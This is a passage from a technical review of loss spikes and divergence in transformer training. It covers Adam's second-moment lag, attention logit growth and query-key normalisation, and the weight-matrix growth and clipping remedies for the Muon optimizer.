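With β₁ = 0.9, the bound on the ratio is about 7.3 when β₂ = 0.999, but only 1.2 when β₂ = 0.95 and 1 when β₂ = 0.9. They argue that in a model with billions of parameters, some parameters will come close to the maximum, and the resulting jumps can set off a chain reaction. The optimizer they propose uses the same constant for both averages, which caps the ratio at 1, and training with it rarely spiked even at ten times the learning rate. The optimizer also changes the power in the denominator and the form of the momentum, so this result doesn't show that the cap alone prevents spikes.

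Both explanations attribute the spike to the long memory of v, but they predict different gradients before it. The maximum of 7.3 requires a long series of gradients with the same sign, each about 11% larger than the one before. In an overshooting run, the gradient along the steep direction changes sign at nearly every step, which keeps m small. Recording the signs just before a spike would help distinguish the two explanations.

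A cleaner test of the late response would start two runs from the same checkpoint, saved shortly before a spike. The first run would keep β₂ = 0.999 while the gradients shrink and lower it as soon as they grow, so that v responds faster. The second, a control, would get the same overall cut in step size without the faster response. If only the first run avoided the spike, the delay in v would be a necessary part of the cause.

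Results from large runs are the hardest for this account to explain. Molybog and colleagues used β₂ = 0.95 for all their models, including the 546-billion-parameter one that spiked repeatedly. At that setting, v gets halfway to a new level in only 14 steps, and this short delay might explain why most of the model's spikes passed so quickly. But the delay was just as short in the two smallest models, which had no spikes, so something else must explain the difference. The models also differed in depth, batch size and learning rate.

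### Layers that stop moving

Molybog and colleagues attribute their spikes to a different sequence that also starts with shrinking gradients. In the 546-billion-parameter model, four layers had gradient norms well below ε = 10⁻⁸. In those layers, ε dominates the divisor, so the updates become tiny and the weights almost stop changing. With nearly constant weights and very large batches, successive gradients become nearly identical. The ratio m/√v then approaches +1 or −1 for every weight in the layer, but ε keeps the actual updates close to zero.

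Meanwhile the rest of the network keeps changing. Eventually the frozen layer's features no longer fit some batch, and the layer's gradient jumps above ε. All the layer's weights then move by about η in the same step, the next gradient is larger still, and the loss rises. This would explain the PaLM replay, because skipping the batch avoids the trigger, and the same batch is harmless once the layer is no longer frozen. Bai and colleagues observed spikes in full-batch training, so an unusual batch is not always necessary.

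The measurements support parts of this sequence. In some layers of the larger models, the distribution of m/√v over the layer had two peaks, and the number of such layers grew during training. No layer of the two smaller models had two peaks. Around the spikes, gradients in the early layers rose one step before the loss did. However, the two peaks also formed and vanished without a spike, so they are not sufficient to cause one.

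The mathematical argument for why these updates diverge has a gap. It assumes that a random vector in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the vector of its signs, which is true only if a few entries are much larger than the rest. For independent Gaussian entries, the cosine between the two vectors is about 0.8 however many dimensions there are, so an update made of signs still points largely downhill. The conclusion that the learning rate must shrink in proportion to the number of parameters also depends on modeling the Hessian as the square of a random matrix.

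The two accounts imply opposite changes to ε. Bai and colleagues raise it, because a small divisor makes the steps too large. Molybog and colleagues suggest lowering it, or setting it to zero, so that no layer freezes. To test both, one could restart copies of a large run from the same checkpoint, each with a different ε. Fewer spikes at higher values would favour the first account, and fewer at lower values would favour the second. Molybog and colleagues report that in early high-precision experiments, lowering ε or resetting the optimizer's averages prevented the two peaks from forming, but they don't say whether it prevented spikes. They also blame Adam partly because every large run they knew of used it, and they acknowledge that a comparison with SGD is missing.

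### Sharper valleys and shrinking weights

A run can also cross the threshold because the raw curvature rises. Li, Xu and Zhang proposed in 2025 that regions of lower loss tend to be sharper, so a run that makes progress eventually becomes unstable. Adam's spikes on the parabola, where the curvature is constant, show that spikes can occur without this rise. Rising curvature may still contribute in real networks, and Bai and colleagues expect the two effects to act together in large models. One could estimate how much each contributes by recomputing the preconditioned curvature just before a spike, first with the current Hessian and the v from several hundred steps earlier, then with the Hessian from that earlier step and the current v.

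*Weight-norm Criticality* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) identifies one way the curvature can rise. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If a normalisation layer follows a weight matrix, shrinking the whole matrix doesn't change the output, so L(αu) = L(u) for the weights u and any positive α. Differentiating this twice shows that the gradient scales as 1/α and the curvature as 1/α², so halving the weights quadruples the curvature.

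Under plain gradient descent, this gives a smallest safe norm

c* = √(ηρ/2), with ρ = ‖u‖²λ

where λ is the largest curvature with respect to u. For example, weights with a norm of 10 and a curvature of 50 give ρ = 5,000. At η = 0.01 the limit is a norm of 5, where the curvature has risen to 200, exactly 2/η.

Li and colleagues tested the combination of normalisation and weight decay on MNIST, using fully connected networks with and without normalisation. Stronger weight decay produced spikes only in the normalised networks, so neither ingredient was enough alone. They trained these networks with SGD, which has no second-moment estimate, so spikes do not require Adam. In other normalised networks, the loss spiked when a layer's norm stayed below its predicted limit, although they filtered out brief crossings before making this comparison.

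They also trained a 187-million-parameter transformer with weight decay of 0, 0.5 and 1, and stronger decay led to more spikes. Exempting the feed-forward layers from decay made spikes rarer and lowered the loss. All these runs used β₂ = 0.999, the value at which Bai and colleagues saw spikes in a model of the same size and shape. The spikes could therefore have come partly from v responding late.

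The two mechanisms may reinforce each other. As the weights shrink, their gradients grow as 1/‖u‖, and so does √v once it has caught up. The preconditioned curvature then grows only as 1/‖u‖, more slowly than under SGD. But at the peak learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step, the same rate at which an average with β₂ = 0.999 discounts past squared gradients. So v could lag behind the growing gradients and offset less of the rise in curvature. Four matched runs, with high and low β₂ and with and without weight decay, would show whether decay still causes spikes when v responds quickly.

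We can't identify the mechanism from growing gradients alone. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, attributes the rise in gradient norm late in long language-model runs to the interaction of weight decay, normalisation and the learning-rate schedule. A simple correction removed the rise and lowered the loss throughout training.

### Momentum resets and clipping

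*SPAM* (2025) tries to limit the damage from spikes with a version of Adam that resets the momentum and clips gradient spikes. It reports better results than Adam at several model sizes, which suggests that unusually large gradients do harm that ordinary Adam doesn't repair. Ordinary clipping may not be enough, since both sets of 187-million-parameter runs limited the total gradient norm to 1 and still spiked.

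Adam can also recover too slowly after a large gradient, so the improvement is not specific evidence for a late rise in v. *SPAM* reports gradient spikes of up to 1,000 times the typical size. At β₂ = 0.999, a single gradient that large raises v about 1,000-fold and makes the following steps about 32 times smaller relative to the gradients. v takes nearly 7,000 steps to fall back to twice its old value. Clipping would prevent this slowdown even in a run that was never close to its stability threshold. In the five-stage account, a spike ends when large gradients enter v, and clipping also keeps them out. Testing the reset and the clipping separately, and comparing spike counts as well as final losses, would show which of these effects matters.

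## Attention logits and query-key normalisation

Attention layers can make training fail in a way that doesn't depend on Adam's memory. The queries and keys grow, the attention logits grow with them, and each token ends up attending almost entirely to one other token. The usual remedy is query-key normalisation, which rescales queries and keys to a fixed size before multiplying them. It allows models to train at learning rates that would otherwise make them diverge. Experiments that directly impose large logits confirm that they can ruin training, but it is less clear what makes the logits grow.

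### From large logits to one-hot attention

An attention logit is the product of a query and a key, so doubling both the query and key weights makes it four times as large. In most other layers, doubling the weights only doubles the output. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this is why attention logits are the first quantity in a transformer to become very large.

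Large logits push the attention weights towards a one-hot pattern, with a weight of 1 on one key and 0 on the rest. If the logits of two keys differ by g, the softmax gives the key with the larger logit a weight of p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and the derivative of p with respect to g is p(1 − p).

| Logit gap | Weight on the leading key | Derivative p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
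| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

The gradient to the queries and keys is multiplied by this derivative, which is about 2,300 times smaller at a gap of 10 than at a gap of 2. At a gap of 10, the layer therefore gets almost no signal to correct a wrong choice of token.

A layer without a gradient should stop learning rather than diverge, but Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, report that one-hot attention tends to come with large gradients. One possible reason is that some keys have nearly tied logits. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) derives a bound on the softmax's sensitivity that grows as 1/T, where T is the temperature, which divides all the logits. Cutting T from 1 to 0.1 multiplies every logit by 10. Attention then hardly responds to a change in the model's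 weights if one key already has a clear lead. But if two keys are nearly tied, the derivative of their attention with respect to the gap between their logits is still about 0.25, and the same change in the model's weights moves that gap ten times as far.

### Reproducing the failure in small models

Henry and colleagues introduced query-key normalisation in 2020. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues used a version of it to stop runaway attention logits in a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Few groups could afford to study the problem at that size, but Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that much smaller language models fail in the same way if the learning rate is high enough.

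They summarise each model's tolerance as its learning-rate sensitivity:

average over η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*]

Here ℓ(η) is the final validation loss at learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training and ℓ* is the best loss at any of the rates. The seven rates range from 0.0003 to 0.3. Taking the minimum of ℓ(η) and ℓ₀ means that a diverged run counts as no worse than an untrained model. For example, if the untrained loss is 10.4, five runs reach the best loss of 3.0 and two diverge, the sensitivity is 2 × 7.4 / 7, or about 2.1. A model that learns nothing at any rate would score zero, the best possible value, so the measure is useful only alongside the losses.

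Without query-key normalisation, larger models began to diverge at lower learning rates. Normalisation made models considerably less sensitive to the learning rate, and one with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. But sensitivity still rose with model size, and faster with depth than with width, so normalisation doesn't remove everything that makes larger models harder to train.

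In Wortsman and colleagues' runs without normalisation, every model whose largest attention logit exceeded about 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the logits of smaller models and used it to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed this level, and so diverge, at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

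Logit size could be a good predictor without being a cause, so the researchers also set it directly. In a model with 10 million parameters, they rescaled the queries and keys so that the largest logit was approximately a chosen number. The loss got worse at around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers. This shows that large logits are enough to prevent useful learning, whatever normally produces them.

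However, one-hot attention may not be necessary for the instability. The instability still occurred when the team replaced the softmax with a squared ReLU, which sets negative logits to zero and squares the others. This function doesn't level off at large logits as the softmax does, so the failure in that model must arise in another way. The softmax may still contribute to the instability in ordinary transformers.

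The same experiments are relevant to the disagreement about ε, the small constant in Adam's divisor. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model with normalisation and a learning rate of 0.3, some gradients shrank to about the default ε of 10⁻⁸, which made the updates too small. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the run diverge. This favours Molybog and colleagues, who suggest lowering ε, over Bai and colleagues, who raise it. But both groups were explaining spikes, whereas Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence at an extreme learning rate.

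### Entropy collapse

Zhai and colleagues use the entropy −Σ p_j ln p_j of a token's attention weights p_j to measure how widely the token spreads its attention. With 1,000 tokens, the entropy is 6.9 if attention is uniform and 0 if it is one-hot. In a vision transformer, doubling the learning rate made the entropy fall almost to zero as training diverged. They call this drop "entropy collapse".

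They also proved a lower bound on the entropy. Let T now be the number of tokens, X the matrix of their vectors, and W_Q and W_K the query and key weights. Let σ be the spectral norm of W_K W_Qᵀ multiplied by that of XXᵀ. Then

entropy ≥ ln(1 + (T − 1)β) + σ√(T(T − 1)) β / (1 + (T − 1)β)

with β = exp(−σ√(T/(T − 1)))

For 1,000 tokens, the bound is 6.4 at σ = 5, 0.48 at σ = 10 and 0.00004 at σ = 20. A small spectral norm therefore guarantees that attention stays spread out. A large one makes collapse possible but not certain, because attention is uniform whenever all keys have the same logit, however large that logit is.

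Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W with

Ŵ = (γ/σ(W)) W

where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The spectral norm of the new matrix is γ. Since γ has no upper limit, σReparam mainly controls how *fast* the norm can grow. When the gradients contain little noise, one Adam update to a matrix of width 1,024 can have a spectral norm of 32 times the learning rate, but an update to the single number γ is only about as large as the learning rate. Fixing the spectral norm without γ also kept training stable, but it cut accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, from 82.2% to 69.8%.

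The team trained a vision transformer with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up, and seven diverged. With σReparam and no normalisation layers, all eight converged, to an average accuracy of 81.4%. In translation models with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers, two of three runs diverged without σReparam and none did with it, although translation quality was slightly lower than in the one run without it that didn't diverge. These models used σReparam in every linear layer, so the results don't show that its effect on attention prevented divergence.

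Changing the attention temperature is a more direct test. Zhai and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet and at epoch 10, during warm-up, suddenly cut the temperature in every layer from 1 to 0.1. The entropy in the first layer fell almost to zero, the curvature rose above 38/η and training became unstable. The same cut at epoch 50 lowered the entropy less, and the model recovered, though with lower accuracy. At epoch 10, temperatures below 0.15 caused instability, while those between 0.16 and 1 did not. To check whether any sudden change would destabilise training, they also raised the temperature to 100. Accuracy dropped, but the model recovered.

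This is the strongest causal evidence in the study, because the intervention changed the logits and training failed. Zhai and colleagues still say it is unclear whether entropy collapse causes instability. Their caution is justified because the cut lowers the entropy but also makes each weight update change the logits ten times as much, and either effect could have caused the failure.

The curvature measurements don't settle the question. For Adam, the threshold of 38/η applies to the preconditioned curvature, but the team compared it with the raw curvature. They also measured curvature only once per epoch, which is too rarely to show whether it rose before training became unstable. A better experiment would simultaneously cut the temperature to 0.1 and the learning rate of the query and key weights tenfold. The entropy would still fall at first, but each step would change the logits about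 as much as before. If training still failed, low entropy itself would be the more likely cause.

Zhai and colleagues saw no entropy collapse in a 32-layer language model trained with a form of SGD. They suspect that masking, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, made collapse less likely. But masking alone does not prevent divergence, since Wortsman and colleagues' language models also had it and diverged with large logits when trained with AdamW at high learning rates.

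### Why the logits grow

Attention logits could grow because queries and keys become longer or because they point in more similar directions. In the runs by Wortsman and colleagues, only the lengths increased.

*QUEST* (2026), which proposes a different form of attention, explains how query and key lengths could make each other grow. The derivative of a logit with respect to the query is proportional to the key, and vice versa. If attending to a token lowers the loss, training makes both longer, and the longer key then strengthens the gradient on the query. Adam weakens this feedback because it divides out the size of the gradient, but if both lengths still grow at a constant rate, the logit grows with the square of time.

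On this account, logits grow partly because concentrated attention is useful. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a report on a model that makes predictions from tables, suggests the same explanation for attention heads that need only a few relevant rows, and says some growth is likely even in stable runs.

The speed of growth may matter as much as the size. If one step changes the queries Q by ΔQ and the keys K by ΔK, the matrix of logits changes by approximately

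(Q ΔKᵀ + ΔQ Kᵀ)/√d

where d is the length of each query. Large keys therefore amplify every change in the queries, and vice versa. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, respond by reducing the learning rate of the query weights as the key weights grow, and the other way round. If the key weights double in size, the query weights get half the learning rate.

In models with about 1 billion parameters, trained for 5,000 steps at a base learning rate of 0.03, lowering the rate for the query and key weights alone stabilised training. The instability therefore depended on how fast these weights changed. QK-Clip, which shrinks the same weights whenever a logit exceeds a limit, did not stabilise training at that base rate. This suggests that limiting the size of the logits may not be enough, although QK-Clip acts only after a logit has become too large. The lower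 learning rates also kept the largest logits low, so the results don't fully separate the effects of logit size and how fast the weights change.

Query-key normalisation limits both the size of the attention logits and how fast they grow. The length of the normalised query no longer depends on the query weights, so once those weights are large, an update of a given size turns the query by a smaller angle. This would prevent failure whether the original problem was the size of the logits, the speed of their growth or the feedback between queries and keys, so we can't infer from its success which one was responsible.

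### Growth after normalisation

Most versions of query-key normalisation multiply the rescaled vectors by learned gains. With gains of 1 and d = 128, no logit can exceed √128, or about 11.3. If the gains on both queries and keys grow to 3, the limit rises to about 102.

The gains do grow in some models. In the NVIDIA Kumo Tabular model without normalisation, growing attention scales led to abrupt rises in the gradient norm and the loss. With normalisation, the gains in one layer kept growing while the loss stayed nearly constant, and the gradient norm rose only later. The developers added weight decay to the scale to limit its growth. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), however, the largest logit levelled off in a 400-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The paper attributes the remaining growth to the gains.

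Normalisation can also fail if it covers too many heads together. OLMo-3, an open language model, normalises the queries of all heads in a layer jointly, and does the same for the keys. This fixes only their combined size, so the queries and keys of one head can grow while those of the others shrink. With 32 heads, the logits of a single head could in principle be 32 times as large as if each head were normalised separately.

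*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes persistent logit growth in a model with this design. The model's developers compared runs with AdamW and with Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole, and then changed only the normalisation in the Muon runs. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth. They conclude that the growth came mainly from combining Muon with layer-wide normalisation. This comparison is better evidence of the cause than the usual success of normalisation, because both sets of Muon runs had normalisation and only one showed the growth.

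### What normalisation costs

The length of a query determines how sharply its token concentrates attention, and the length of a key helps determine how much attention its token gets from others. Normalisation removes both kinds of information. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) proposes QK-MAP, which encodes the length in periodic functions of fixed overall size. In models with 190 million to 7 billion parameters, QK-MAP had lower training and validation loss than either standard attention or query-key normalisation. The lost information therefore seems useful, and a model can keep it without letting the vectors grow.

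Normalisation also seems to hurt performance when a model is extended to longer texts. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports this effect and finds it slightly larger when each head is normalised separately. The choice that stopped logit growth in the Muon runs may therefore weaken long-context performance. Other design choices matter too. Among the paper's normalised models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, scores on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, ranged from 35.0 to 52.9 at 64,000 tokens.

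Normalisation also slows training. Anson and Aitchison trained about 10% faster with adjusted learning rates instead, though normalisation gave a slightly lower loss in standard attention.

### Attention sinks and gates

Interpretability researchers have found two oddities in trained transformers that may be connected to stability. Many heads put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is, making it an attention sink. A few entries in the residual stream, called massive activations, are far larger than the rest.

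A common explanation for sinks is that attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Putting much of that weight on one token requires a large gap between logits. If the other tokens all have equal logits, one token among 4,096 needs a logit about 8 higher to get 47% of the attention.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports experiments that deliberately create attention sinks in Llama-3, a trained language model. Preventing a token in the middle of the text from attending to earlier tokens turned it into a sink. Amplifying the variance of a token's vector also turned that token into a sink. These experiments identify a cause of sinks, but they don't test whether sinks make training unstable.

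In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each attention head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. A gate near 0 gives the head another way to contribute little. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation fell from 1,053 to 94.

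The gate also made higher learning rates usable in 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters. The results below are perplexities (e raised to the power of the loss), so lower is better.

| Training data | Peak learning rate | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion tokens | 0.004 | 7.42 | 7.29 |
| 400 billion tokens | 0.008 | 9.20 | 7.33 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.0053 | 7.36 | 7.10 |
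| 1 trillion tokens | 0.008 | Diverged | 7.08 |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gate helps by reducing massive activations, which would otherwise cause rounding errors in BF16. They also tried to reduce these activations by clipping the output of every attention and feed-forward layer to between −300 and 300, or −100 and 100. Training at a learning rate of 0.008 still failed, so they conclude that large activations in the residual stream are not the only cause of instability.

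However, the clipping itself may have done damage. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that very large entries serve to shrink the others, because normalisation layers divide the whole vector by its root mean square. If one of 2,048 entries is 1,000 and the rest are about 1, normalisation makes the rest about 22 times smaller. The paper finds that clipping the large entries disrupts this rescaling, worsens performance and sometimes causes divergence. Gates can provide the rescaling instead. The failed clipping runs are therefore weak evidence against massive activations as a cause.

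Qiu and colleagues also trained a variant with the gate on the values instead of the head's output. The largest activation fell to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Training this variant at a learning rate of 0.008 would help show whether removing the massive activations is enough for stable training, or whether the attention sink has to shrink as well.

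## Muon and the growth of weight matrices

The optimizer Muon limits the size of each update to a weight matrix but not the size of the matrix itself, so many small updates can add up to very large weights. Whether it is more stable than AdamW depends on the measure. In one small comparison, the gradient norm fluctuated less with Muon. In another, both optimizers failed at the same learning rate. The developers of Kimi K2, a large language model trained with Muon, added a safeguard against exploding attention logits.

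### Equal steps in every direction

Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024 for the weight matrices inside a network. The remaining parameters, such as embeddings and normalisation gains, usually stay with AdamW. For a weight matrix W with gradient G, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Allocation*, write the step as

M_t = μM_{t−1} + (1 − μ)G_t

O_t ≈ UVᵀ, where M_t = UΣVᵀ

W_{t+1} = W_t − ηκO_t

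Here M is the momentum (a running average of gradients), μ sets how slowly past gradients decay in that average, and κ is a fixed scale that depends on the shape of the matrix. The singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ splits M into separate directions, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ give the strength of each.

Muon replaces the momentum matrix M = UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ, which sets every singular value to 1. Suppose M has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.01. Gradient descent with momentum would move 1,000 times as far along the strongest direction as along the weakest, while Muon would move equally far along all three. Computing the singular value decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, which bring the singular values close to 1.

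The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, so each update has a spectral norm of about ηκ, regardless of the gradient's size. Muon also has no second-moment estimate that could lag behind changes in gradient size, as Adam's can.

For a square matrix of width 1,024, a common choice is κ = 0.2√1,024 = 6.4. The entries of the update then have a root mean square of 0.2η, which is typical of Adam, and the update's spectral norm is 6.4η. This is the smallest spectral norm possible for a matrix of this shape with that root mean square. A rank-one update with the same root mean square would have a spectral norm of about 205η.

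### How bounded steps add up

Over T steps, the spectral norm of the weights can grow by up to Tηκ. At η = 0.002 and κ = 6.4, one step adds at most 0.0128, but 10,000 steps in the same direction can add 128.

Individual rows can grow too. Every row of a square UVᵀ has length 1, so Muon moves each row of the weights by the same distance at every step. If these movements are unrelated, the length they add after T steps grows only with √T, reaching about 1.3 after 10,000 steps, but persistent movement in one direction adds far more.

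Weight decay limits this growth. With decay strength ω, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηω, which balances the largest possible growth when the spectral norm reaches κ/ω, or 64 for ω = 0.1. This limit is loose, and the weights approach it over roughly 1/(ηω) steps, or 5,000 in this example. Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) object in *Muown* that weight decay shrinks every direction alike, including those that aren't growing, and can slow early training.

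### Gradient norms in the Tucano 2 pilot

The clearest evidence that Muon trains more smoothly comes from a pilot study for a family of Portuguese language models, reported in *Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 12,000 steps, or about 25 billion tokens. One copy used AdamW with a peak learning rate of 0.0007. The other used Muon for the hidden weight matrices, with a peak rate of 0.007, and AdamW for everything else.

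At each step they recorded the norm of the gradient over all parameters. The standard deviation of its change from one step to the next, which they call volatility, was 0.191 with AdamW and 0.077 with Muon. The Muon run also ended with a lower perplexity.

Volatility is an absolute measure, so it also falls when the gradients are smaller. Dividing the standard deviation of the gradient norm by its mean corrects for this, and the runs were much closer on that ratio, at 1.79 for AdamW and 1.61 for Muon. But the ratio describes the spread over the whole run, so dividing the volatility itself by the mean norm would be a fairer check. Neither volatility nor this ratio measures loss spikes or how high a learning rate each optimizer can tolerate. Corrêa and colleagues also warn that they tested only one model size in a short run.

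The researchers adopted Muon anyway and saw no sign of exploding gradients when they trained their 0.6-billion-parameter model on about 408 billion tokens. When they continued training existing Qwen3 models, however, the combination with Muon consistently did worse than AdamW alone. They suspect the cause was a mismatch between the optimizer's state and the pretrained weights.

### Kimi K2 and QK-Clip

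The best-known evidence against Muon's stability comes from Kimi K2 (unrelated to the *K2-Horizon* models), whose developers reported that attention logits exploded under Muon. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes the largest logit rising steadily, often nearly linearly, which leads to overly concentrated attention and gradient spikes.

Kimi K2's developers did not rely on query-key normalisation. According to *Musec* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026), it doesn't fit multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design that never computes the full keys when the model generates text. *QK-Normed MLA* has since combined the two in a small model.

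The developers' remedy, QK-Clip, changes the weights but not the attention computation. It shrinks the query and key weights only when the largest logit S exceeds a threshold τ, and by enough to bring that logit back to τ. For example, if S is 150 and τ is 100, multiplying both sets of weights by √(100/150), or about 0.82, is enough. Muon with QK-Clip is called MuonClip.

*Muon-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that Kimi K2 used a logit threshold of 100. That is a cautious setting, because working models can have much larger logits. The paper measured a largest logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model, and found that 26 to 28 heads exceeded 100. Fine-tuning this model with either AdamW or Muon changed the largest logit by no more than 1%. Muon therefore doesn't always inflate logits, but fine-tuning changed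 the norms of the query and key weights by less than 0.05%, so this result is weak evidence about pretraining.

Kimi K2's developers report that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. This is an impressive record for Muon combined with QK-Clip, but it can't show how AdamW would have done on the same model and data, or how much QK-Clip contributed.

Anson and Aitchison's runs showed that QK-Clip is not always enough at high learning rates. It also acts only on queries and keys, while Muon can enlarge every weight matrix it trains.

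### Growing rows

Lion and colleagues looked for the part of a weight matrix that makes its spectral norm grow. They split the norm into two factors:

‖W‖² = (length of the longest row)² × alignment

The alignment factor is 1 when all the rows that matter are perpendicular and have the same length, and it rises as they point in more similar directions. For example, a matrix with two perpendicular rows of length 3 has a spectral norm of 3, and a matrix with two identical rows of length 3 has a spectral norm of about 4.2.

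In a 500-million-parameter model trained with Muon, the spectral norm and the length of the longest row grew together. Alignment rose briefly at the start and then stayed bounded. Fixing every row at its initial length eliminated the steady growth of the spectral norm. The run with fixed rows used a learning rate of 0.004, twice that of the Muon run, but this difference doesn't explain the result because a higher rate should produce more growth.

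Part of the result follows from arithmetic, because a matrix with fixed row lengths can grow in norm only if its rows become more aligned. The effect on training is more informative. Muown, the optimizer that Lion and colleagues propose, applies Muon to the row directions and trains the row lengths separately with Adam. The table shows the final perplexities of the 500-million-parameter models after 10 billion tokens.

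| Learning rate | Muon, weight decay 0.1 | Muon, no decay | Fixed row lengths | Muown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 14.44 | 14.54 | 14.30 | 14.24 |
| 0.002 | 14.37 | 14.40 | 14.21 | 14.14 |
| 0.004 | 28.37 | 88.15 | 14.22 | 14.13 |

At a learning rate of 0.004, Muon without weight decay failed, while the model with fixed rows trained almost as well as at 0.002. Muon with weight decay averaged 28.37 over three seeds with a standard deviation of 23.59, which is consistent with two runs ending near 15 and one near 56. Weight decay therefore seems to have made failure less likely at this rate, but not impossible.

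Muown's advantage also held at other model sizes. In models with 67, 124 and 308 million parameters, Muown came close to its best loss at all learning rates from about 0.001 to 0.03, while Muon's best learning rate fell as the models got wider. At 2.7 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.002, Muown reached a perplexity of 9.57, but the Muon runs were stopped after 12 hours because their loss was diverging. All these models were dense transformers, and the longest runs used 53 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the number used to train Kimi K2.

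### Flattened singular values

Liu, Wang and Luo attribute the instability to Muon's defining step, which moves the weights as far along a direction with a tiny singular value as along the strongest direction, even though the weak direction may contain mostly noise. They argue that this makes the weights grow, and they cite a similar analysis by Kimi K2's developers.

The optimizer Musec replaces each singular value s of the momentum with min(s, D), where D is a threshold. With D = 0.5, singular values of 10, 1 and 0.01 become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, so the weakest direction stays weak. Soft Musec, the version tested, uses a smooth approximation, Ds/√(s² + D²).

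The experiments compared Soft Musec with other methods on models with 491 million, 613 million and 1.63 billion parameters, at learning rates from 0.01 to 0.8. At low rates, all the methods performed about equally well. At the highest rates, Muon failed at every size, and MuonClip failed in the two smaller models and did much worse than Soft Musec in the largest. Soft Musec and SPECTRA remained stable throughout. SPECTRA, which another group developed at about the same time, clips the update but keeps the unclipped momentum for the next step.

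With Muon at a learning rate of 0.2, the spectral norms of the 613-million-parameter model's attention and feed-forward weights reached 300 to 400. MuonClip somewhat limited the norms of the query and key weights, but those of the other matrices remained large. Either form of spectral clipping kept all the norms below 10.

Clipping helped in these experiments, but it also makes the steps smaller, so the results don't show that flattening was the problem. In the two larger models, the best threshold at high learning rates was 0.05. With that threshold and a learning rate of 0.5, the clipped update has a spectral norm of at most 0.025, the same as a Muon update at a learning rate of 0.025, where Muon also trains well. Soft Musec also converged with D = 1, though with late spikes. Even at that setting, no singular value of its update can exceed Muon's, and many may be far smaller.

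Wu and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that large steps along weak directions are harmful in themselves. At checkpoints from real training runs, they measured which step size along each singular direction of the momentum most reduced the loss on a batch that hadn't contributed to the gradient. The strongest direction was at the edge of stability, and its best step size was small, about equal to the learning rate in use. The best step sizes for the weaker directions were several times larger.

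They then built a variant of Muon that enlarges the steps along the weaker directions. In models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, it reached Muon's final loss with 13.3% to 24.0% fewer tokens. But the best size for a single step gives little evidence about damage that accumulates over thousands of steps, which is what concerns Liu and colleagues.

### Separating the two explanations

The explanations may describe different parts of the same causal chain, in which flattening makes the update move every row at every step, the rows grow longer, and the longer rows raise the spectral norm. If so, fixing the row lengths would block an intermediate step, and clipping the singular values would reduce the flattening that starts the chain.

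An experiment could vary both in matched runs of one model, without weight decay and at a learning rate where ordinary Muon fails:

| Update | Rows free to grow | Row lengths fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened singular values | Failed at 0.004 (500 million parameters) | Trained at 0.004 |
| Clipped singular values, rescaled to the size of Muon's update | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

The rescaling is essential because it removes the advantage of smaller steps. If the clipped runs with free rows also failed, the size of the steps would explain Musec's success better than their shape. If those runs were stable and their rows stayed short, flattening would be a cause of the row growth. If the rows grew without causing a failure, that would be evidence against row length as the decisive intermediate cause.

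An update's size can be measured by its root mean square or its spectral norm, and no rescaling of a clipped update can match Muon's on both. If the root mean squares match, the clipped update has a larger spectral norm, so it takes a longer step along its strongest direction, which tolerates the smallest step. Matching the spectral norms instead gives the clipped update a smaller root mean square. The experiment therefore needs both versions, each run with several seeds.

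Lion and colleagues have already provided the results for the top row. Their runs with fixed rows kept the flattened update and still trained, so flattening alone was not enough to make training fail at that size and learning rate.

### Muon compared with AdamW

Whether Muon is more stable than AdamW depends on how stability is measured. Muon had lower gradient-norm volatility in the Tucano 2 pilot, but this is a narrow result from one run per optimizer. Lion and colleagues directly compared the range of usable learning rates in models with 1 billion parameters, also with one run per setting. They measured perplexity after 20 billion tokens.

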